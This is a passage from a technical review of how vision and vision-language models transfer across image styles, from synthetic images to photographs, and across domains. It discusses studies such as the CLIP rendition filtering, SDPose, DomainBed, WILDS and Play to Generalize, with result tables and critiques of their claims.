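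They then fine-tuned the original model on 1,000 pairs of pictures with squiggles to match. It scored 98.7% on new squiggles and 99.0% on small mazes, which it had to match, not solve. The model had learned no names for the mazes, so it must have compared their shapes in some way. Accuracy fell to 62.8% on ten-by-ten mazes and 61.4% on the most complex squiggles, so the change from curves to straight walls reduced accuracy much less than the extra detail did.

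In *Same or Not?*, Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used photographs from the start, training models to judge whether two product pictures showed the same object. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 55.5% to 66.0% on similar questions about art and from 60.7% to 75.1% on birds. A smaller model gained less, and its score fell slightly on animals and plants. These tests change the subject as well as the style, but they show that training on same-or-different questions can help with real pictures.

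### Renditions in the pretraining data

Two standard style tests for classifiers are ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the sets of sketches and other renditions on which fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy. Their images are not redrawn ImageNet photographs, so the objects, poses and backgrounds change along with the style. CLIP models do unusually well on both tests, but their pretraining data included many drawings and paintings.

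Earlier work had removed close copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still generalised well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so a model trained on them could still have learned the style of the test images.

To remove the style itself, the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand. They counted an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Classifiers trained on most of these labels picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, with thresholds set for 98% precision. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, because in several of them at least 5% of the images were from the wrong category.

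They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
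| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on natural images was 45% as accurate on renditions as the random-sample model, so more than half of the apparent robustness to style depended on images that the filter had removed. Those included ambiguous images, such as collages, as well as clear renditions. But when the researchers replaced 13 million natural images with renditions, the model became more accurate on renditions than the random-sample model and lost hardly any accuracy on natural images.

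Some generalisation across styles remained. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing on tests with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same score. For most of the rendition tests, the ratio of the two models' accuracies stayed near 0.4 as the training sets grew from 4 to 57 million images. The researchers expect the same at larger scales but did not train on billions of images.

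For a fine-tuned CLIP model, ImageNet-R therefore largely measures how much the model retains of what it learned from renditions before fine-tuning. The large CLIP model's drop on this test after fine-tuning on ImageNet is better described as a loss of existing ability than as a failure to generalise to a new style. Familiarity with line drawings might also explain part of CLIP's advantage in the same-different study, though Tartaglini and colleagues did not test this.

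To test a model on a new style, an evaluator must either be able to search the pretraining data for that style or choose one that the data is unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues took the second approach in LAION-C, which uses image distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data.

### Restyled photographs and the choice of tool

Restyling existing photographs avoids the change of content in ImageNet-R. In *SDPose*, Liang, He and colleagues (2025) turned the validation photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, into Monet-style paintings and ukiyo-e, a style of Japanese woodblock print. They reused the original labels, in which annotators had marked 17 points on people's bodies, such as the nose, elbows and knees. The model must locate these points.

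A predicted point at distance d from the label scores exp(−d²/2s²k²), where s is the person's size in the picture and k sets the tolerance for that type of point. Averaging this score over the visible points measures how well the whole pose matches the labels. Average precision (AP) is the model's precision averaged over ten thresholds on that average score, from 0.50 to 0.95.

Reusing the original labels works only if restyling leaves the body where it was. Three people relabelled 100 of the restyled pictures, and their labels matched the originals with an average score of 0.89. This suggests that the bodies remained visible and in place. But Liang and colleagues don't report how well the same people matched the labels on the unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the style. A pose that scores 0.89 would also fail the two strictest thresholds, so even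 careful human labelling would not get a perfect score.

SDPose is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Liang and colleagues compared it with Sapiens-2B, a larger model pretrained on pictures of people. They also tested both on HumanArt, a separate collection of mostly artistic images. The last two rows come from a simpler version of SDPose, trained with and without Stable Diffusion's pretrained weights.

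| Model | Photographs (AP) | Monet style (AP) | Ukiyo-e style (AP) | HumanArt (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapiens-2B | 82.2 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 69.6 |
| SDPose | 81.2 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 71.8 |
| Simpler SDPose, pretrained | 81.3 | 63.5 | not reported | 71.2 |
| Simpler SDPose, from scratch | 74.9 | 52.7 | not reported | 53.8 |

SDPose was slightly worse than Sapiens-2B on photographs but about four points better on both restyled sets. Pretraining added 6.4 points on photographs, 10.8 on the Monet versions and 17.4 on HumanArt. Stable Diffusion's training data contains a lot of art, so part of SDPose's advantage may come from training on these styles. SDPose and Sapiens-2B scored almost the same, 70.1 and 70.3, on photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

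The restyling tool could have given SDPose another advantage. A generator related to Stable Diffusion would probably have produced paintings with textures and shapes that Stable Diffusion represents especially well. SDPose might then have done better on the test without being better at handling paintings in general. Liang and colleagues therefore chose two older tools, StyTR2 and CycleGAN, to avoid bringing in what large pretrained diffusion models had learned. This removes the link between the tool and the tested model, but Stable Diffusion had already been exposed to Monet paintings and woodblock prints.

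They also made colour sketches with Nano Banana, a newer image generator, but left them out of the scores because it sometimes moved parts of the picture slightly. A correct prediction could then have scored lower because the label was no longer on the joint. An evaluator can guard against both problems by checking the positions by hand and restyling the same photographs with several unrelated tools. SDPose's lead over Sapiens-2B held with both older tools, so a peculiarity of one of them is unlikely to explain it.

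## Does training on synthetic images carry over to photographs?

Training on synthetic images often improves a model's results on photographs. In some studies it works about as well as training on photographs, and in others it hardly helps. Developers use synthetic images mainly because the program that makes each image can also label it correctly. A renderer can output the exact distance to every visible point in a scene, which no person could label by hand. The program also lets developers control each factor separately, such as an object's position. To teach models to locate an object, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, drew single shapes on a black background and placed each one in all 81 cells of a nine-by-nine grid. This made every position equally common, whereas in their photographs the most common position was the centre.

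Labels are exact only if a program draws the picture from a precise description. Text-to-image generators don't always produce what the prompt describes. In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) checked 140 generated pictures by hand and found that 31 didn't match the intended answer. Their automatic checker had rejected 30 of these, along with 10 correct pictures, leaving 99 correct pictures and one incorrect one.

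### Many changes at once

A low score on photographs is hard to explain because photographs differ from synthetic images in so many ways. The lighting, clutter and types of object all change. The camera adds noise and blur, and its software sharpens and compresses the picture. The labels change too, because people supply them. In COCO, annotators outlined most objects with rough polygons. In *gen2seg*, Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2026) trained a model on those polygons, and it drew smoother outlines than the ones it had learned from. Such a model can score lower because its outlines are more accurate than the labels.

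An evaluator can print mazes that the maze model has already solved and photograph them, which keeps the content fixed while other conditions change. The first photographs might show the page flat and evenly lit, the next at an angle, and the last on a cluttered table. If each set adds only one change, the evaluator can see which change lowers the score. Most studies use existing collections of photographs instead, so the content changes too.

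### From coloured shapes to COCO

Rizzoli and colleagues tested the effect of clutter separately. They used LoRA to fine-tune five vision-language models on 1,296 pictures of single shapes, training them to name which of nine regions the shape was in. They then tested the models on new single shapes, on pictures with five extra shapes, and on COCO photographs, which contain seven objects on average. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original models on 1,296 questions about COCO photographs, balanced by position and type of object.

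The three middle columns of the table are for models trained on single shapes. The fine-tuned scores are averages over five runs, and some COCO scores differ by up to two points between the paper's tables.

| Model | COCO, before fine-tuning | One shape | Five extra shapes | COCO | COCO, trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 100% | 58% | 43% | 67% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45% | 100% | 89% | 65% | 64% |
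| Molmo | 37% | 96% | 93% | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL | 39% | 99% | 92% | 60% | 61% |
| CLIP | 22% | 100% | 15% | 22% | 36% |

Training on pictures of coloured shapes raised four of the models' scores on photographs by 13 to 21 points. These models still scored far lower on photographs than on synthetic images, but the last column suggests that much of this gap comes from the difficulty of the photographs. Qwen2-VL scored 99% on synthetic images and 60% on photographs. A version trained on photographs reached only 61%, so difficulty accounts for 38 of the 39 points lost and failure to generalise for one. For LLaVA-NeXT, failure to generalise accounts for 24 of the 57 points lost, although its COCO accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs.

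This calculation assumes that 1,296 photographs are enough to learn the task. The researchers also trained on the full COCO set of 161,086 questions with the same settings, but accuracy collapsed for every model except CLIP, and LLaVA-NeXT returned empty answers. A training run that breaks the model provides little evidence about the value of photographs, although the paper concludes that synthetic training outperformed the full COCO set.

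The column for extra shapes helps explain the failures. CLIP fell to 15% when other shapes were present, close to the 11% expected from guessing, so it would probably have failed on any cluttered scene, whether synthetic or photographed. LLaVA-NeXT lost 42 points from extra shapes alone. Qwen2-VL lost only seven, so most of its drop must have other causes. One may be the answer key, which uses the centre of a box drawn around the object. When a large object is near the boundary between two regions, the correct answer can depend on a few pixels.

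CLIP's 36% after training on photographs may not reflect any skill either. The version trained on the full COCO set also scored 36% on COCO and 11% on the synthetic test, with almost no variation between runs. A model that always gave the same answer would score exactly 11% on the synthetic test, and it would do better on COCO if that answer were "centre".

### Segmenting unfamiliar objects

Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash tried a larger change of content. Their task was segmentation, or marking the pixels that belong to each object. They fine-tuned image models to repaint a picture with each object in one even colour and the background in black. Any colours can be used for the objects, because the training loss only penalises a model for varying the colour within an object, using that colour elsewhere, or giving two objects similar average colours. To extract an object, the evaluator picks a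 point at its centre and takes the pixels of nearly the same colour.

The 86,000 training images were renderings of rooms and streets, with labels only for furnishings and cars. Many images showed the same places, because the rooms came from 457 scenes and the streets from five videos of about 15 seconds, repeated from different angles and in different weather. The test sets contained other types of object. The score in the table is the area shared by the predicted and correct regions, as a percentage of the area they cover together.

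| Model | Large objects in COCO | Medium | Small | First-person views | Paintings | Luggage X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 57.0 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 50.2 | 44.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | 57.6 | 38.8 | 8.5 | 40.0 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| MAE-B | 44.6 | 17.8 | 2.9 | 28.9 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| DINO-B | 35.0 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 14.8 | 29.4 | 14.9 |
| SimpleClick | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The reference model is SAM, a specialised segmentation model trained on 1.1 billion labelled regions. The other four models were trained only on the synthetic furnishings and cars. Stable Diffusion matched SAM on large objects and came close on paintings, but did very badly on small objects. That failure may have more to do with image resolution than with the change to photographs, since Stable Diffusion was trained on images of about 480×640 pixels and SAM on 1024×1024.

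When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on COCO photographs instead of synthetic images, its score on large objects rose from 57.6 to 64.0. The model trained on synthetic images therefore reached 90% of the COCO-trained model's score, even though the COCO training set included the tested types of object. On first-person views, the model trained on COCO did worse, at 35.2.

The pretrained network and the parts added to it also mattered. MAE-B had learned to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, and the researchers kept both its encoder and its decoder, the half that produces pictures. SimpleClick starts from the same pretrained encoder but adds a new component to predict the regions. The researchers attribute SimpleClick's failure to this component having trained only on furnishings and cars. That is plausible, but an evaluator would also want SimpleClick's in-distribution score,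 because a result near 1% could come from a failed training run.

DINO-B, which learned its features without generating images, scored lower, and the researchers attributed the difference to generative pretraining. But DINO-B also had a different output stage, a frozen Stable Diffusion decoder connected through a new layer, so pretraining was not the only thing that differed.

### Depth from videos of synthetic people

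*Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the video generator Wan 2.1 to perception. Such a generator normally starts from noise and removes it over many steps. The adapted model, GenCeption, instead takes a clean video and produces a second video in a single step, in which brightness represents depth, for example. The researchers made 7,500 training videos by animating 800 scanned people with 200 recorded motions in front of varied scenes.

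The depth tests used KITTI (driving footage) and ETH3D (indoor and outdoor scenes). The error is the average of |d − d*|/d*, where d is the predicted depth and d* is the correct depth.

| Pretrained model | Training videos | KITTI error | ETH3D error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, 0.6 billion weights | 7,500 | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| VideoMAE V2, 1 billion | 7,500 | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion | 7,500 | 9.9% | 6.8% |
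| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 7,500 | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion | 8,080 | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 8,080 | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| VGGT-Ω, a specialised model | about 3 million | 4.1% | 1.6% |

The larger Wan model, trained on videos of synthetic people, estimated depth in real street scenes with an error of 6.0%. This is strong evidence of transfer, although the backgrounds of the training videos had also exposed it to scenes. The paper says that GenCeption sets a new state of the art on all benchmarks, but VGGT-Ω has a lower error on two of them.

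The extra 580 videos came from three other synthetic collections, including Virtual KITTI, which recreates streets from KITTI. With these videos, the smaller Wan model's error fell by 39% on KITTI but only 18% on ETH3D. Synthetic training data can thus closely resemble the test photographs without containing any of them, and evaluators should report when it does.

Wang and colleagues also report that GenCeption generalises from people to animals and robots. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, some of them impressive, such as a cat with its whiskers picked out in more detail than the training labels had. These pictures can show that the model sometimes succeeds, but not how often. The researchers trained on real images and videos for one further task, segmenting an object described in words, so that result doesn't test transfer from synthetic data.

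### Two results on the same photographs

Two studies fine-tuned vision-language models on synthetic images and tested them on CV-Bench, a set of questions about real images. Its 2D part covers counting and relative position, and its 3D part covers depth and distance. Zhou, Yin and colleagues found clear gains, but *The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) reports little gain.

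For VisionFoundry, a language model wrote 10,000 question-answer pairs on ten perception tasks and described a picture for each, which an image generator then made. After one pass through this data, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 67.3% to 72.4% on the 2D part and from 66.0% to 76.5% on the 3D part. MiMo-VL-7B gained 4.7 and 11.4 points, while Llama-3.2-11B gained only 1.3 and 0.9. The researchers had frozen Llama's language component to limit forgetting, which may also have limited what it learned.

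They also compared photographs and synthetic images directly. They captioned a set of photographs, wrote questions and answers from the captions, and generated a new image from each caption. Training on the synthetic images gave a CV-Bench-3D score 2.6 points higher than training on the photographs with the same questions and answers. The researchers take this as evidence that synthetic images have additional training value. The difference could also come from label quality. If a caption describes a photograph wrongly, the questions and answers based on it will be wrong for the photograph but may be right for an image generated from the caption.

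Percept-V consists of 30 tasks with simple shapes, such as counting circles, sorting lines by length and following arrows through a grid. Ghosh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 60,000 of these pictures, varying which parts of the model they updated: the vision encoder, the language model, or the projector that connects them. ColorBench also tests basic perception, but with real images.

| Parts trained | Percept-V | CV-Bench | ColorBench |
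|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 73.9% | 46.3% |
| Vision encoder | 75.8% | 72.5% | 42.6% |
| Language model | 82.6% | 58.9% | 44.6% |
| Language model, with LoRA | 75.2% | 76.7% | 47.5% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 84.2% | 69.5% | 46.3% |
| All three | 84.3% | 77.6% | 46.0% |

Training all three parts raised the score on new synthetic pictures by 66 points, but CV-Bench rose by less than four points and ColorBench fell slightly. The paper reports no catastrophic forgetting, yet fully training only the language model lowered the CV-Bench score by 15 points. That model was less than two points behind the best one on Percept-V, so the loss was almost invisible on that in-distribution test. LoRA avoided the loss but scored lower on the synthetic tasks.

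### Task, variety and pretrained model

The difference in tasks explains Percept-V's lack of transfer better than the plainness of its images does. Rizzoli and colleagues used single shapes that were just as plain, and training on them helped four models on photographs. Their models had to identify which region the object was in for both the shapes and the photographs. The tests for Percept-V changed the questions as well as the images. A model that has learned to sort lines by length has no obvious advantage in judging which of two chairs is closer. VisionFoundry's ten tasks included depth order, relative distance and spatial relationships, which are close to the tasks in CV-Bench.

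Percept-V's small gains are therefore weak evidence about synthetic images in general. A fairer test of the shift to photographs would keep the task the same and change only the images, for example by training a model to count drawn circles and then asking it to count coins in photographs. Percept-V's model also started higher, scoring 73.9% on CV-Bench before fine-tuning, while the smaller Qwen model in VisionFoundry started at about 67% and had more room to improve.

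The variety needed in training images seems to depend on the task. For naming an object's region, about 130 pictures of shapes gave most of the improvement on COCO. Segmentation needed more variety. When Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash limited the labels for rooms to five types of object, Stable Diffusion scored 47.6 on large COCO objects, compared with 56.1 for ten types and 57.6 for the full set. Training on simple textured solids, such as cubes and spheres, gave 47.1.

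The choice of pretrained model can matter more than any of this. Training on the same shapes added about 20 points for three vision-language models but nothing for CLIP. After training on the same videos of people, V-JEPA's error on KITTI was almost four times that of the larger Wan model. The models also differed in size and pretraining data, so these results don't show why some did better.

### What "zero-shot on real images" means

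Many of these papers call their results on photographs zero-shot, but they use the term differently. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that the model was not trained on the benchmark's own training set. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash use it more strictly, to mean that the model has had no segmentation labels for the types of object in the test.

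Both definitions allow the model to have seen photographs before fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion's pretraining data included more than two billion images, and MAE's included all of ImageNet, which contains many animals. Moving from synthetic images to photographs therefore takes these models away from their fine-tuning data and back towards their pretraining data. Photographs would be a much harder test for a model trained from scratch on renderings.

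Gabeur and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly gives access to abilities a generator already has. They fine-tuned Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, to produce pictures that a program can convert into measurements. In segmentation, for instance, the prompt assigns a colour to each class and the model paints each class in its colour. The fine-tuned model, Vision Banana, did slightly better than specialised models at estimating depth and the orientation of surfaces. It learned both tasks from synthetic renderings. For segmentation it trained on web images that other models had labelled, so its strong results there aren't evidence of transfer from synthetic images.

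Their argument rests on how little they changed the generator. They fine-tuned it on its original training data mixed with a small amount of vision data. People preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures to the original's in 53.5% of comparisons for new images and 47.8% for edits. This shows that fine-tuning did little damage to its image generation, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned from the new data.

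### Recovered knowledge and new learning

The most direct comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Open Vision Banana*, their public counterpart to Vision Banana. They used ReasonSeg, a test in which a model must find the region that fits an indirect description, such as the place where a pianist should sit. A language model first rewrote each description to name the object. The four-billion-weight version of the open image generator FLUX.2 Klein scored 24.1 before fine-tuning and 67.9 after. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 without fine-tuning or rewritten descriptions. On this task, there is therefore good support for the claim that Nano Banana Pro had the ability before fine-tuning, but much less for the same claim about FLUX.2 Klein.

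A low score before fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. A generator might find the right object but paint it the wrong colour. Jadon and colleagues found many errors of this kind even after fine-tuning. On street scenes, the larger of their two models that had not trained on the test datasets averaged 65.6 with a single assignment of colours to classes. Taking a majority vote for each pixel across 20 different assignments raised the score to 73.9 without further training.

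*Open Vision Banana* (2026), a separate project with the same name, trained one small add-on for a frozen image editor. The adapted editor got the relative depths in a scene nearly right, but not their absolute scale. Perhaps the editor already represented relative depth, while the add-on had to learn scale.

Wang and colleagues also trained Wan's architecture from random weights on their synthetic videos, and it learned almost nothing. Pretraining was clearly necessary, but perhaps only because it makes such a large network easier to train, so this result doesn't show that the pretrained model already represented depth.

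To find out how much of the gain from fine-tuning, s − s₀, comes only from learning how to answer, an evaluator can fine-tune a control model on questions with the same format that don't teach the skill. If f is the control's score on photographs, then

s − s₀ = (f − s₀) + (s − f)

Part of the gain comes from the format and general practice, and the rest from the skill itself. VisionFoundry makes it possible to estimate each part because it also trained a separate model on each of its ten tasks. On CV-Bench-3D, the original model scored 66.0%. Training on questions about depth order raised this to 72.4%, but training on questions about colour and appearance raised it to 73.7%. With the colour model as the control, the depth model's gain of 6.4 points divides into 7.7 for format and general practice and −1.3 for depth. The −1.3 may be noise, but there is no sign that the synthetic images taught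 the model much about depth. Most of the improvement probably came from better use of abilities the model already had.

To test whether fine-tuning had taught their models something new, Rizzoli and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier at each layer of the language component to read the object's position from the model's internal activity. In three of the four models they examined, the position became easier to read after fine-tuning, even for COCO photographs, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than how those models expressed their answers. In the fourth, LLaVA-NeXT, the position became slightly harder to read on photographs.

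None of these comparisons shows whether the model would have generalised to photographs if it had never trained on any. To test this, researchers would have to remove photographs from the pretraining data and retrain the model, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings and paintings for CLIP. This would be very expensive for a large image generator, and only the developer could do it if the pretraining data is secret.

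## What counts as transfer to another domain?

Researchers use the phrase "cross-domain transfer" for three different results. For example, a model fine-tuned to name the animals in wildlife camera photographs has transferred to a new source if it also names the same species in photographs from new cameras. It has transferred to new classes if it recognises species that were absent from fine-tuning, and to a new task if it gets better at another job, such as counting the animals.

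Success on a new source shows that the model doesn't depend on anything specific to the training cameras, though it may still depend on something all the cameras share. Success on new classes shows that the model kept or gained an ability that isn't tied to the training species. Success on a new task suggests a more general skill, but the model may only have become better at answering questions.

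### Leaving one domain out

The usual test for a new source uses a collection with the same classes in several domains. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on all but one domain, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for each domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduces DomainBed, a benchmark built from seven such collections. The table shows scores on three of them for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, taken from an earlier version of the paper (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020).

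| Collection | Classes | Images | Accuracy on each domain when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 9,991 | Photographs 97.8%, art 88.1%, sketches 79.1%, cartoons 77.9% |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 15,588 | Everyday photographs 77.3%, product pictures 76.5%, art 62.7%, clip art 53.4% |
| DomainNet | 345 | 586,575 | Photographs 60.6%, clip art 58.4%, sketches 49.7%, paintings 46.3%, infographics 19.2%, quick drawings 12.8% |

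In all three collections the model did best on photographs. They may be easier to recognise, but ImageNet also consists mostly of photographs, so leaving them out of fine-tuning didn't make them new to the model. The average for DomainNet was 41%, but scores for individual domains ranged from 13% to 61%, so evaluators should report each domain separately.

### Plain fine-tuning and special methods

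Many researchers have designed training methods for this kind of test. Most of these methods use information about which domain each training image came from, whereas plain fine-tuning ignores it and minimises the average error over all the images. CORAL, for example, penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. IRM searches for features on which the same last layer works best in every domain.

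Before DomainBed, researchers tested domain generalisation methods with different networks and amounts of tuning, and some didn't explain how they chose their settings. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network and tried 20 random settings for each held-out domain. They repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models. When they chose settings by accuracy on unseen images from the training domains, plain fine-tuning averaged 66.6% over the seven collections. The best special method, CORAL, averaged 67.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Another method, RSC, had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, but it scored 85.2% under the shared conditions, slightly less than plain fine-tuning at 85.5%.

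Some of this similarity is built in, because many of the special methods behave like plain fine-tuning under certain settings, such as a penalty of zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that their result holds only for the conditions they tested.

The rule for choosing settings can matter more than the method. One of the seven collections, Colored MNIST, contains red and blue handwritten digits in two classes. In one version, colour predicts the class better than shape does in the training domains, but the relation between colour and class is reversed in the test domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training domains, IRM scored 10.1% and plain fine-tuning 10.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so both were relying on colour. When they chose settings using images from the test domain, IRM reached 65.2% and plain fine-tuning 30.0%. The higher scores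 aren't fair estimates of generalisation, but they show that IRM could learn to rely less on colour, and that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had rejected the settings that achieved this when they chose by accuracy on the training domains.

### Changing the pretrained model

The choice of pretrained model can make a much bigger difference. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models without special methods, holding out only one domain in each collection. The table compares a large vision transformer with the earlier DomainBed results for ResNet-50.

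| Held-out domain | ResNet-50, plain fine-tuning | ResNet-50, best special method | Large transformer, plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, art | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet, clip art | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |

On DomainNet's clip art domain, the best special method added 1.1 points, while changing the model added 19.4. The comparison even favours the special methods, because each row uses the one that scored highest on that domain.

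An evaluator therefore learns little about a fine-tuning method by comparing results from different pretrained models. Suppose a developer applies a new method to the large transformer and scores 77% on clip art. Plain fine-tuning of the same transformer scores 77.8%, so the new method has probably made the model slightly worse, even though 77% is far above 59.5%, the best earlier result for ResNet-50. To credit a method with an improvement, the evaluator has to compare it with plain fine-tuning of the same pretrained model, tuned with equal care.

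The table doesn't show which property of the transformer helped, because it differs from ResNet-50 in size, design and pretraining data (the transformer used the larger ImageNet-21k). Other comparisons in the study separate some of these factors. Larger models of the same design generally did better, and so did models of the same size and design with more pretraining data. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better, but EfficientNets, a family of networks designed by automated search, did worse after fine-tuning than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

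A larger pretraining dataset is also more likely to contain images from the held-out domain. Naganuma and colleagues left CLIP models out of their main results because web collections contain images like DomainNet's sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that renditions in its training data explain much of CLIP's success across styles, and they count four of DomainNet's six domains as renditions.

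Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how far accuracy after fine-tuning depends on what a CLIP model had already learned. For each test image, they calculated the cosine similarity between the pretrained model's features for the image and for a caption with the correct label. They then fine-tuned the model on other domains and grouped the test images by this similarity. Accuracy was almost zero for some of the lowest-scoring images and close to perfect for the highest-scoring ones. The similarity predicted accuracy much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking picture.

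All the special fine-tuning methods tested did poorly on images that the pretrained model had matched badly with their labels, and a recent method did slightly worse on these images than a combination of older ones. The newer methods' high overall scores therefore came mainly from images that the pretrained model already handled well. Some of the badly matched images may be ambiguous or mislabelled, in which case no fine-tuning method could be expected to classify them correctly.

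### Hospitals, cameras and wheat fields

Developers who need a model to recognise cartoons can usually collect some for training, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have no labelled images of its own. WILDS, a benchmark of real applications by Koh and colleagues, therefore holds out sources such as hospitals, cameras and countries from training.

In its tumour test, Camelyon17, models fine-tuned in the ordinary way averaged 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one. Guessing would score 50%, so accuracy above chance fell by more than half. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the main difference between hospitals is how they stain the tissue. The wildlife test covers 182 species and weights them equally. Its score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on new cameras. Cameras differ in background, lighting and angle, but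 also in how often each species appears, so the drop isn't due only to new scenery.

Images from a new source may also be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than others, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out. To allow for this, Koh and colleagues trained a reference model after replacing some of the training images with images from the test countries, keeping the training set about the same size. The reference model scored 63.3% in those countries, compared with 49.6% for a model that had never trained on images from them, so difficulty can't explain the 13.7-point gap.

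The number of held-out sources limits the conclusion as much as the number of images does. Camelyon17 has more than 450,000 image patches, but they come from only five hospitals, one of which is held out for testing. A good score is strong evidence about that hospital but only weak evidence about other hospitals. The wildlife collection spans 323 cameras, split at random between training and testing, so it supports a broader claim about new cameras.

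Special methods also helped little here. On new wildlife cameras, plain fine-tuning scored 31.0, CORAL 32.8 and IRM 15.1. At the new hospital, plain fine-tuning had the highest average of the four methods tested, but repeated runs of the same method varied so much that the ranking is uncertain. Not every change of source causes a drop like those in WILDS. For example, WILDS omits a collection of driving scenes because changing the location hardly affected the results.

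### Predicting one shifted test from another

An evaluator can't test every hospital, so it would help to know whether success on one new source predicts success on another. The broadest evidence comes from Wenzel and colleagues, who studied more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks on 172 pairs of datasets. The pairs covered ten tasks, and the classes stayed the same within each task. The relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy varied even within one collection, DomainNet. Models that were more accurate on its clip art, after training on it, also tended to be more accurate on sketches, but models trained on its infographics all scored close to zero on quick drawings, however well they did on infographics.

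Wenzel and colleagues removed the part of shifted accuracy that in-distribution accuracy could explain. Accuracy on the task's other shifted datasets was still the best predictor of what remained. Accuracy on images artificially corrupted by effects such as noise and blur added little to the prediction, as did resistance to adversarial attacks. A pretrained model's robustness on ImageNet variants added little predictive value beyond its ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

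One real shift can therefore help predict another, and artificially damaged images are a poor substitute. But every dataset used for prediction had the same classes as the dataset being predicted, and the result is an average over tasks. The result doesn't show that success on new hospitals predicts success on new diseases, or that success on redrawn mazes predicts success on street maps.

### New classes

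An ordinary classifier can't pass a test on new classes because its last layer has no output for them. The test needs a model that can accept new class names, as CLIP does, or a task that doesn't involve naming, such as segmentation, where a model can outline an object without classifying it.

A good score can mean that fine-tuning preserved an existing ability or that it taught a skill that applies to any class. Comparing the model with its pretrained version helps distinguish these. After Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images with their two penalties, it could still name the everyday objects in CIFAR-10, but hardly better than before. The CLIP model trained on squiggles in the same-different study is a better example of a skill that transfers, because it could also compare characters and photographed objects.

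Many tests of new classes also change the source of the images. For example, satellite images and CIFAR-10 differ in viewpoint, resolution and subject, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of these. With wildlife cameras, the evaluator can keep the source fixed by leaving some species out of fine-tuning and testing on photographs of those species from the cameras used in training.

### From games to other tasks

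Testing a model on a new task changes the question as well as the images. Sometimes the training and test tasks clearly share a rule, as mazes and street maps do. In other cases the link is only a hypothesis. For example, several groups have trained vision-language models on games and then tested them on unrelated questions, hoping that the games would teach general skills such as planning.

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the strongest claims of transfer to another domain. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two games, with 36,000 examples of each. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and the model chooses the next move for one of them. In Rotation, the model sees two views of an object and decides whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The trained model beat the original in nine of ten Snake matches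 and scored 71.9% on Rotation with new objects, compared with 47.4% for the original.

The researchers then tested the model on seven Atari games it had not trained on. Its total score was 2,251, compared with 1,253 for the original model. This total overstates how widely the skill transferred, because the games use very different scoring scales. Ms. Pacman alone accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points. The trained model scored higher on five games, lower on Breakout and the same on Pong.

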